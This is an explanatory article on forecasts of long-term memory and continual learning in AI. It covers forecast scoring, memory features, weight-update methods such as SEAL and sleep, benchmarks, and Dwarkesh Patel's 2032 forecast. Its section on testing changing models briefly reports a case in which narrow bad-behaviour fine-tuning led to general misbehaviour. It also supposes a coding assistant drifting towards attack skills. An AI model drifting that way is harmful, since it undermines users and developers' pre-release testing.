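# Forecasts of long-term memory and continual learning in AI, and the track records of short-term AI predictions

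## What long-term memory and continual learning mean, and how a forecast is scored

Continual learning in artificial intelligence means lasting improvement from experience after a system's release, without the loss of older abilities. Long-term memory is narrower. It is information that a system keeps from one session and can use in later ones, wherever it is stored. Language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, do both unevenly, and some researchers, executives and commentators have given dates and probabilities for when that will change.

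For example, an assistant might count refunds as revenue in a sales report on Monday. When the user points out the error, it fixes the report and gets the next three right. But when the user opens a new session on Tuesday and asks for another report, it counts refunds as revenue again. The modest version of the forecast is about when assistants will reliably retain a correction like this from one session to the next. The ambitious version is about when months of such corrections will make an assistant better at a particular job the way they make a person better at it.

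### Where a language model can hold information

There are three places: the weights, the context window and notes outside the model.

A neural network's weights are numbers that each set how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. Training gradually adjusts them until the network gives useful output, and they store what the model has learned about subjects such as grammar or accounting. Developers normally freeze the weights at release. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, points out that praising or correcting a model in a chat does not change its weights.

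The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and any attached documents. Monday's correction was in this window, so the later reports on Monday came out right. Several companies' models can take in one to two million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Transformer puts two million at about 25 novels. But each new session starts with a new window.

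Outside notes are files or databases that the software around the model keeps between sessions. The software copies notes that seem relevant into the context window, and the model reads them like any other text. Transformer compares this to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. If Monday's correction went into such a file, Tuesday's report may well come out right, provided the assistant wrote a usable note, the software fetched it, and the model applied it correctly to a report slightly different from Monday's.

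A model can also improve in more than one way. In-context learning means getting better at a task from material in the context window, with no change to the weights. Work on large language models demonstrated it on a broad scale in 2020. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Developers use both methods before release.

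The obvious way to fix Tuesday's mistake would be to keep training the model after release on each day's corrections. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of older abilities when a network trains on new material. The same weights support many skills, so an adjustment that fixes how the model handles refunds can damage an unrelated skill. Researchers described the effect in 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) improve with experience. It first appeared in toy networks, and Transformer reports that it also affects large language models.

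Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old training material in with the new, penalising changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, or leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of extra ones on top. A popular form of the last approach is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Transformer compares to sticking notes into a cookbook. This works for small changes, but not for turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. Frozen weights also protect a model from hostile users, who could teach it to be racist if it updated on everything its users told it.

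### Whether written notes count

In 2026 the organisers of a small survey of AI safety researchers proposed a three-part definition. An agent is an effective continual learner to the extent that it undergoes lasting updates while in use, gains new abilities efficiently from those updates, and does not catastrophically forget old ones. By this definition, continual learning is a matter of degree. An assistant that needs five thousand examples to learn about refunds does undergo updates, but it learns far less efficiently than the employee who needed one remark. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* sets the goal as the highest average reward over an unlimited future, given a fixed limit on computation, and a learner can meet that goal without remembering everything.

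Two comments on the survey took this definition to require changes to the weights, which would exclude a model that writes instructions for its own later use. The organisers' eventual wording let notes, tools and surrounding software count as well. *Continual Learning Exam* makes the same choice in a formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the agent retains outside them, e for the latest experience, and U for the procedure that uses that experience to update θ, s or both. If the weights are frozen, all the learning goes into s. The benchmark's creators tested only systems with frozen weights, so a system could get a perfect score by keeping good notes.

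Whether notes count as continual learning can shift a forecast by years. Someone who counts them can reasonably hold that assistants already have a crude form of it and that the open question is how good it will get, while someone who doesn't is waiting for companies to change how they train and run their models. The two could name very different dates even if they agreed about every product that will appear before 2030.

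Both sides have a decent argument. An employer cares whether Tuesday's report is right and has no reason to care where the correction was stored, and people can read notes. But a note helps only if the software finds it, it takes up room in the context window, and much of what an experienced worker knows is hard to write down. Current models also seem to struggle with many interlocking facts when those facts appear only in the context window. Notes will probably help a lot with refunds and less with judgment, but that is a guess about how the technology will develop that a definition can't settle.

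Under any definition, a test has to separate learning from plain ability, since a strong model may do well on its fortieth task because it would have done well on its first. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) does this by running the same system twice, once with its experience from earlier questions and once starting fresh on each question. The difference in score is the "gain", which is then divided by the room for improvement. If the fresh run averages 0.40 out of a possible 1 and the experienced run 0.55, the gain is 0.15, or a quarter of the 0.60 available. In one of the tests, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with deliberately obscure labels, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars, and it scores higher the fewer exploratory searches it needs. Halfway through, the database's tables get new names and some columns a new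 format, so a system that only stores old notes will start to do worse.

### Questions with a definite answer

No one can yet score the forecast "Continual learning will be solved by 2028", because it lacks resolution criteria, the rules, fixed in advance, that decide whether a forecast came true. A version that could be scored might ask: will an assistant on public sale on 31 December 2028, after being corrected on 20 mistakes in one week, repeat no more than two of them in new sessions the following week, with no reminder from the user? Someone would still have to name the testers and choose the mistakes. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, use propositions of this kind. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), which used such markets to test how well language models forecast, gives the example that President Trump will officially meet Emmanuel Macron in 2025,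 which must resolve as yes or no.

Small changes in a question's wording can change a forecaster's probability a lot. One respondent to the safety researchers' survey gave a 40% chance that continual learners would be widespread within three years, but would have given about 65% if the question had asked only for working prototypes. Even questions with careful criteria can be scored wrongly. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that the betting site Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially, and that one automated method of looking up answers had an error rate of 1 to 5%.

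### Scoring a probability

The simplest score for questions with definite answers is the share on which the forecaster leaned the right way, but it ignores how confident the forecaster was. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 60%, for which Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. Both lean towards yes, so both are right 60% of the time, even though Alice gave the exact probability and Bob was far too confident.

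The Brier score tells them apart. Let p be the stated probability, from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score on one question is

(p − y)²

and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Lower is better. Alice can expect 0.24 and Bob 0.40.

The main alternative is the logarithmic score,

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

which comes down to the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. With natural logarithms, the two scores come out as follows.

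| Stated probability | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Logarithmic, if yes | Logarithmic, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

A person who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25, whatever happens. That makes 0.25 a useful baseline, because a forecaster who does worse would have done better by answering 50% every time. The bottom row shows how the two rules differ. The worst possible mistake gets a penalty of 1 under the Brier score, but a "certain" forecast that fails gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, which no later success can offset.

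With either rule, forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. Take someone who says 80% about events that do happen 80% of the time. Four times in five the Brier score is 0.04, and once in five it is 0.64, so the expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If the same person exaggerates to 95%, the expected score worsens to about 0.18. If they retreat to 50%, it worsens to 0.25. In general, when the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is

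q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no choice of p can reduce it. The second is the penalty for stating something other than q, and it is zero only when p equals q. The expected logarithmic score is also best when p equals q. For the 80% events, a forecaster who states 80% scores −0.50 on average, while one who states 95% scores a worse −0.64. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating q gives the best expected score.

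Wrongly settled questions weaken this property slightly. If 2% of all answers are recorded the wrong way round, a forecaster gets a better expected logarithmic score by saying 98% than 99.9%, even when the outcome is certain. Paleka and colleagues make this point more generally.

Yang and colleagues scored 23 language models on 1,367 events that had resolved before 11 October 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.184, and the betting markets' prices scored 0.187. Neither is very far from 0.25, but about three quarters of the events were in sport, where many outcomes are hard to predict. A good score depends on how hard the questions are, so 0.18 might be excellent or very poor on a different set.

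### Calibration, and what an average can hide

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To check it, one counts how many of the events that a forecaster gave about a 70% chance came true, which should be about 70% of them. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' forecasts often drift towards 50%, so an event with a true probability of 85% might get a forecast of 60%. By the formula above, this raises the expected Brier score from about 0.13 to 0.19.

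But a forecaster can be well calibrated without much insight. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope, and 100 questions asking whether each will be the one. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about who will be chosen. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One in five of the 10% forecasts comes true, so the calibration is worse, although the forecast is more useful. Both of the other scores improve, the Brier average from 0.0099 to 0.0085 and the logarithmic average from −0.056 to −0.032. The Brier averages are close only because 95 of the questions were easy for both forecasters.

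Mixing easy and hard questions can badly distort a track record. Someone who always states the correct long-run frequency b of a type of event has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for even-odds questions and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues compare two forecasters on a set with 50 questions of each kind. One knows exactly which rare events will happen but has no insight into the even-odds questions, while the other has some insight into the even-odds questions but none into the rare events.

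| | 50 even-odds questions | 50 rare-event questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| States only the long-run frequency | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Moderately good on even-odds questions | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

The forecaster who predicts rare events perfectly has a clearly worse average score. For anyone worried about sudden breakthroughs or disasters, that forecaster may still be the more useful one, and the average alone doesn't show this.

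Yang and colleagues found that scores generally improve as the resolution date approaches, because more information is available, and they left out every forecast from the last three hours. A record of forecasts for next month therefore cannot be compared with a record of forecasts for next year without a common benchmark, such as a betting market's odds on the day each forecast was made.

One lucky guess can also improve a forecaster's scores on many related questions. Paleka and colleagues observe that many political and economic questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 American election, so a forecaster could top a ranking by treating that result as certain. The winner of a 2022 contest admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. Forecasts about AI are related in a similar way. Benchmark scores, company revenues and coding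 milestones all depend partly on the general pace of progress, so someone who guesses that pace correctly for one year may score well on twenty questions because of that one guess.

### From a median date to yearly forecasts

People forecasting continual learning more often give a median date than a probability for a single yes/no question. The median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone gives the end of 2030 as the median for some milestone. This can be turned into a series of yes/no forecasts about whether the milestone will be reached by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028, and so on. But the median gives only the probability for the end of 2030, which is 50%. The other probabilities depend on how the forecaster distributes the chances across earlier and later dates.

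The simplest assumption is that the milestone, if it has not arrived already, has the same chance of arriving in every year. With a median of four years, the probability that it arrives within t years is then 1 − (1/2)^(t/4), and the chance in any one year is about 16%. A second forecaster with the same median might instead expect the work to need a few more years and then finish quickly.

| Will it have happened by the end of | Same chance every year | Slow start, then quick |
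|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16% | 3% |
| 2028 | 29% | 12% |
| 2029 | 41% | 29% |
| 2030 | 50% | 50% |
| 2031 | 58% | 69% |
| 2032 | 65% | 82% |

If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2028, two of the six questions have resolved to no. The first forecaster's Brier score so far is about 0.055 and the second's is about 0.008. A third person, who said 0% for every year because they thought the milestone was impossible, has a perfect score of 0. If the milestone then arrives in 2029, the four remaining questions all resolve to yes, and the third person gets the worst possible score on each. So a forecast can be only partly scored until all its questions resolve, and the early scores favor whoever expected the event latest. The questions are also not independent tests, because one event can settle several of them at once.

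Even an ideally calibrated forecaster should see half of all such events come after the median date, so a missed median does not by itself show that a forecast was bad. A median can also move later without the forecaster changing their mind. For the forecaster who gives the milestone the same chance every year, each year without it pushes the median back by a full year, because at 16% a year the median is always four years away. For the slow-start forecaster, a 2027 without the milestone pushes the median back by only about a month.

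### Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

These forecasts often use two measures of AI capability, largely because a question can be resolved by checking a number. The first is the time horizon, which researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. At the time, OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

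METR (2026) put the margins of error for its time horizons at roughly a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the strongest models, so the answer to a question about whether one model beats another by 10% is close to chance. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the November update added far longer and more open-ended tasks. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer who does not know the project. The time horizon therefore leaves out most of what an employee gains from months in the job, which limits what it can show about continual learning.

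The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into one scale. The index uses a statistical method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). A high score does not guarantee good work in an office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

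## What AI systems could remember and learn after release by late 2026

By December 2026, AI assistants could often remember a correction from one session to the next, usually by saving notes. The released weights stayed the same, and methods for updating them after release existed mostly in research papers.

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues define continual learning as learning that happens automatically while the system works, whether through the context window, notes or the weights. They exclude new versions from the developer and one-time fine-tuning ordered by a user. So a company that releases a better model every three months has not achieved continual learning in this sense, even if it trained the new model on records of how people used the old one.

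### Fitting a long task into the context window

An agent that works for hours reads files and runs programs, and the accumulated text eventually fills even a million-token context window. The usual remedy is compaction. When the window is nearly full, the software has the model summarize the work so far, then replaces most of the older text with the summary. The agent continues from there until the window fills again.

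According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, earlier agents lost track of their work and began to make things up after a few dozen interactions. OpenAI has since added compaction to the interface developers use to build agents on its models.

A summary can leave out a detail that later matters, so the method of compression makes a difference. *Context Language Models* (2026) compared a newer way of managing context with the style of summary that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses. Both methods ran on the same open model with a context limit of 32,000 tokens. On one set of coding tasks, they did equally well, but the newer method used 70% as much computation as the Codex-style summary. On another, the newer method scored 73.7% against 67.0% and used 91% as much computation. These gains are useful, but they only help an agent finish its current task.

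### Notes about the user

OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in April 2024. When a user asked it to remember something, ChatGPT added the item to a list and used it in later chats. OpenAI has since acknowledged the limits of that version. ChatGPT added to the list only during a chat, and usually only after a strong hint, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Using it could feel like talking to someone who takes a few notes and forgets everything else. Entries also went out of date, so a note about a July trip would be stale by August.

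In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well as the list, and introduced a background process it calls dreaming, which goes through the chat history and organises the memories without being asked. A new version followed in June 2026, first for paying subscribers in the United States. According to the news site The Decoder, it keeps a written profile of the user under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, which the user can read and correct.

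OpenAI tested the new version itself. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and that the score for keeping memories accurate over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. Both outlets put the score for following the user's preferences at 71.3%, but The Decoder reports a rise from 31.4% and Windows Report a rise from 55.3%, perhaps because they start from different years. Either would be a large improvement. If the recall score is a share of test cases, ChatGPT still missed about one fact in six.

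In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory, even though ChatGPT had had a memory feature for eighteen months. That score would be hard to defend for the whole product, but it is easier to understand for the model alone, without the notes that the software keeps.

### Files and skills that agents write for themselves

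Coding agents keep notes about the project as well as the user. A memory file might record the command that runs the tests, or a warning never to edit a certain folder by hand. The software loads this file at the start of each session. A skill file holds instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with small programs attached, and the software loads it only when the task seems to need it. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's developer interface now supports a standard format for skills.

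Agents can also write the skills themselves. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on 12 rounds of code repair in which the same families of problems recurred. A model proposed new skills based on its latest work, and the software tested them and kept those that passed. Hidden tests during the rounds measured the agent's performance on the family it had just practised and on the others.

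The experiment changed only which tasks could retrieve a skill, and kept the proposed skills, the decisions to accept them and the completed tasks the same. That change alone determined whether a skill that was useful in its own family of tasks helped or hurt overall. For example, advice to check the time zone first helps with a calendar bug but is a distraction when fixing a login page. Adding a skill to an agent's notes doesn't overwrite the model's weights, but it can still cause a kind of forgetting, because the agent may do worse at an old task if it retrieves the new skill at the wrong moment.

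Stronger models may make better use of their notes. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that a file-based memory helped Claude Fable 5 three times more than it helped the earlier Opus 4.8 in the card game Slay the Spire, though a company's own result on one game is weak evidence.

### Training a model on what it has just read

Fine-tuning a model on each new document is the most direct way to change its weights after release, but it works surprisingly badly. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) tested a model on questions about short passages that it could not see while answering. The model got 31.9% of the questions right before any training on a passage and 33.4% after fine-tuning on it.

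One likely reason is that a single passage provides very little training data. People remember a text better after they have put it in their own words and drawn some conclusions from it. SEAL, a method that Zweiger and colleagues published in 2025, does something similar. The model reads a passage and writes several new texts based on it. For each text, the software makes a separate copy of the model, fine-tunes that copy on the text using LoRA, and tests the copy. The text earns a reward of 1 if the copy improved and 0 if it did not. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write texts like those that were rewarded. In the same test of passages, SEAL scored 46.7%. The method takes a lot of computation because every candidate text needs its own round of fine-tuning.

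Test-time training, a related method, turns the input a model has just received into a small training exercise and adjusts the model's weights before the model answers. *Continual Learning Exam* points out that this contributes to continual learning when useful adjustments stay in place for later work. If the software discards the adjustments after each answer, the method is closer to an elaborate way of processing the input.

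### Hope and the sleep framework

An ordinary language model has memory at two extremes, a context window that changes with every word and weights that stay fixed. Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) introduced a model called Hope with several speeds of memory in between. Part of the network is a chain of blocks, and each block updates its weights on its own schedule. For a block that updates every C steps, the rule is

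θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ − Σ ηₜ∇L(θₜ; xₜ), if i is a multiple of C

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ, otherwise

θ stands for the block's weights, x for the incoming text and L for the model's error on that text. ∇L is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the error fastest, so the update shifts the weights the opposite way, by an amount that η controls. The sum runs over the steps since the last update. One block might update every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. The faster block picks up new material quickly but soon overwrites it, while the slower one changes less and keeps more.

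This delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it. *Nested Learning* treats catastrophic forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, because a network of fixed capacity has to lose some old information to store new information. The sleep framework of Behrouz and colleagues therefore adds capacity. The model alternates between a waking phase, when it takes in new material, and a sleeping phase, when it takes in little or nothing and reworks what it has already learned.

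The first stage of sleep, called consolidation, begins when a fast block is due for an update:

1. The software calculates the fast block's new weights but does not install them yet.
2. It sets up two versions of the model. The "teacher" is the model as it stands, with recent material still in the fast block. The "student" has the fast block's new weights and a small set of extra weights in the next, slower block.
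3. It trains only those extra weights, until the student's output resembles the teacher's.
4. It installs the update, clears any extra weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block, and switches on the new ones in the slower block.

Step 3 has two parts. One compares the probabilities that teacher and student give to each next word. Behrouz and colleagues found that a student trained this way had the knowledge but made poor use of it, so they added an exercise in imitation. The software cuts off a text by the teacher partway through, the student completes it, and the reward is

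r = γ·r(meaning) + (1 − γ)·r(wording)

where r(meaning) is 1 if the completion means the same as the original and 0 if it doesn't, r(wording) depends on how closely the two texts match token by token, and γ sets the balance.

The second stage is also called dreaming, but it produces training material, unlike ChatGPT's feature of that name, which writes notes. It adapts SEAL by using a randomly chosen part of the network to help generate the texts, to mix in unrelated knowledge. The software keeps the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones for variety, and then fine-tunes and assigns rewards as SEAL does.

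In the passage test, the model learned from either one passage at a time or 200 together, then answered questions without seeing the passages.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, with four speeds of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

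Both SEAL and sleep clearly beat plain fine-tuning. The gap between them is much less certain, because with 974 questions in the larger test, chance might account for a three-point difference. Most of the gain disappears without the dreaming stage, which sleep takes from SEAL. The best system still got more than half the questions wrong, on passages that an ordinary model could have looked up if they had been in its context window.

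A second experiment tested a model with about a billion weights on eight abstract puzzles. The success rate was 0% with examples in the context window, 10% with test-time training, 72.5% with SEAL and 80% with sleep. With so few puzzles, the difference between SEAL and sleep amounts to less than one puzzle. Behrouz and colleagues had already removed puzzles that stayed unsolvable under standard settings.

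The experiment closest to continual learning tested translation from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from the models' training data. When a model learned both languages in turn, ordinary in-context learning lost most of its gains. Hope with three stages of consolidation did almost as well as it did after learning only one language. Plain fine-tuning caused so much forgetting that it did worse than in-context learning in at least one language. This is good evidence that consolidation protects older material, at least when a model learns two things.

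Months of work would involve far more than two, and the model cannot keep adding weights forever. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building spare weights into the model at the start and switching them on as needed, so someone has to decide in advance how much the model will ever learn. The models they name in their experiments have between one and eight billion weights, much smaller than the leading commercial models. Google Research's *The sleep framework* brought the work to a wider audience on 27 October 2026, but a version of the paper had been public since September 2025.

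### Testing a model that keeps changing

Even a continual learning method that worked perfectly would make models harder for developers to test. Companies test a model before release and assume that the results will hold for every user. If the weights change with experience, users' copies diverge. Start-ups such as Engram want to train a separate model for each user. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that retesting such systems after every change would be infeasible.

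Training also has unintended side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues recount that when one developer rewarded a model for a "nerdy" personality, the model started to mention goblins more often. That change was harmless, but they also describe a case where fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behavior led to bad behavior in general. A coding assistant that learns through weight changes might become fluent in attacks after months of helping a security researcher. If the system stores what it learns in notes instead, a developer can read them and delete the worst. The risk of side effects may keep weight changes out of products for some time after they work in the laboratory, so forecasts about products should allow for the delay.

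### Whether systems improve with practice

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 systems on the six tasks of Continual Learning Bench in the first half of 2026. As before, gain is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieved through experience. The simplest systems kept the whole history in the context window. Others used a notepad that the model updated at every step, or software such as Mem0, which automatically extracts memories and fetches the most relevant ones.

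| System | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code (coding agent) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE (a "playbook" of lessons) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
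| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything beats dedicated memory systems. This is right for the notepad and ACE, but too strong for Mem0. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and keeping everything tied, with margins of error of six to nine points, and Mem0 led 22.4% to 18.9% on their leaderboard in late November 2026. Keeping everything is also easier in these tests because the task sequences are short, ranging from 12 sales forecasts to 120 hands of poker. An assistant that had worked somewhere for a year would have far too much history to fit in any context window.

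More capable models did not reliably learn better. Opus 4.7 gained less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, at 16.4%. These results fit poorly with Anthropic's Slay the Spire result, and they are a reason for caution about any forecast that assumes general progress alone will bring learning on the job.

Results also differed a lot between tasks. In one task, the system has to map the radio transmitters in a band of frequencies from a series of scans, although many transmitters are silent at any moment. Systems that carried their map forward improved steadily. In another, which uses medical studies with inconsistent definitions, systems learned almost nothing and seemed to follow coincidental patterns in the data. Systems commonly failed by reaching a wrong conclusion early and keeping it after feedback showed it was wrong.

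Asawa and colleagues also split the gain into two parts, based on when a task changes, such as when the database gets new table names. Stability is the gain on the first question after a change, when the system has only older experience to draw on. Plasticity is the gain on the questions that follow, when it can learn from new feedback. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the most stability but was slower to pick up new information. Claude Code and the systems with the full history were generally more plastic, and GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability. Two systems with a similar overall gain can therefore suit different jobs.

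In *AgentCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested how much the choice of tasks affects such results. They built task sequences in which part of an earlier solution, or evidence from it, would be useful later, and compared them with ordinary sequences that offered no such guarantee. Memory designs differed clearly in plasticity on the purpose-built sequences, but mostly did not on the ordinary ones. On held-out tasks, which tested whether learning generalized, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 connected tasks in each of five fields, found that working through them in order generally helped, but the benefit varied widely with the field and the model. An assistant's apparent ability to learn therefore depends heavily on how repetitive its work is.

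*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. Five agents worked through series of machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic or electricity use, with 30 minutes for each problem. One version of each agent kept its files and conversation from earlier problems, and another started fresh every time. The main measure was the best score so far, averaged over the 30 minutes. An agent that jumps from 0 to 80 points after three minutes and stays there averages 72, while one that makes the same jump after twelve minutes averages 48.

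On this measure, all five agents did better with experience. Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved the most, by about 21 points each. Claude Opus 5 gained 7.5 points, GPT-5.6-Sol 6.1, and GPT-5.4 3. But the average lead from experience shrank from 24 points a quarter of the way through to 1.2 at the deadline, when only two of the five agents were still ahead. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol finished slightly worse on average with experience than without it.

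Much of the benefit may just be a quicker start. With experience, Kimi K3 produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner, and at a score of 80, that head start alone adds about 24 points. An employer would still value this, since experienced staff also get started faster, but it isn't the same as doing better work. The smaller gains are also uncertain. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6-Sol, and this measure varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the gain itself. They made only one comparison for each of the other agents. All five agents gained, which is better evidence because it would happen about one time in 32 if experience made no difference.

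They also tried giving the agents only written insights from earlier problems. Relevant insights changed where the agents began and what they tried, but did not consistently improve the final result, so recording a lesson seems to be easier than using it to get a better result.

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to office work. Each of its 120 tasks, drawn from 89 professional roles, has five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an engineer's assistant compares two versions of a chip design, traces a bug, adapts the fixes, checks their security, and writes a notice for customers, reusing its earlier findings. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. Even with some feedback and a second attempt after each failure, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol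 in Codex passed 33.2% of the assignments.

These scores understate how much of the work the agents got right, because each assignment has about 27 criteria on average and missing one fails it. An agent that met each criterion 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 44% of the assignments it attempted. The pass rate alone also can't distinguish what an agent learned from what it could already do. The median system's pass rate rose by 5.3 percentage points on the second attempt, which came with feedback, but some of that gain would have come from having another try.

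### What was in use and what was still missing

Compaction, saved memories, memory files and skill files were in commercial products by December 2026. A forecast that required only that an assistant remember some facts and corrections between sessions had already come true, although the assistant would sometimes miss one. SEAL, Hope and the sleep framework are research projects. They show that a small model can learn new facts or a second language by updating its weights, while forgetting less of what it knew before.

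It was still unclear whether AI systems do better work when their weights are updated than when they keep good notes. *Continual Learning Exam* tested only systems with fixed weights, as did Qin and colleagues. Asawa and colleagues also left out methods that change the weights, but hope other researchers will add them. In late November their leaderboard still had the original 12 systems, none of which used a model released after that spring.

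Nobody had properly compared AI systems with new employees either. Snorkel AI, which helps to run Continual Learning Bench, was still working on human scores for some of its tasks, so nobody could say whether a gain of 25% is poor or respectable by human standards. The tests are also short. One from Epoch AI gives agents ten playthroughs of a game and scores only the last two, and the longest sequence in Continual Learning Bench, 120 hands of poker, would take two people an afternoon. None of them covers several months of an assistant's work in one job, which is what the more ambitious forecasts are about.

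## Dwarkesh Patel's forecast of 2032 for learning on the job

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, published an essay explaining why he expected human-level AI later than many of his guests did. Patel (2025) had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools from language models to help produce the show. The experience convinced him that the lack of continual learning was a huge problem, and he gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as a person does by 2032. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him about this problem. Others gave dates from 2026 to about 2035, partly because they were predicting different achievements.

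### The two bets

Patel's 2032 forecast is for an AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar work. For example, after six months as his video editor, the AI would understand his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human would after the same time.

This forecast is more specific than most about continual learning, because someone could run the test. Patel could hire a person and an AI on the same day and compare their work six months later. But "any white-collar work" covers far more than video editing, and an AI might pass in one job years before it passed in all of them. The essay also gives only the year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, assumed that it meant the end of 2032 and thought the terms needed more detail before anyone could bet on them. Since the test takes six months, an AI released in October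 2032 could not pass it by the end of that year.

Patel also gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small firm's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to collect receipts from different websites, email people for missing invoices, fill in the form and send it to the tax authority. This mainly tests computer use, which means operating ordinary software and websites. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told Patel to expect something similar by the end of 2026.

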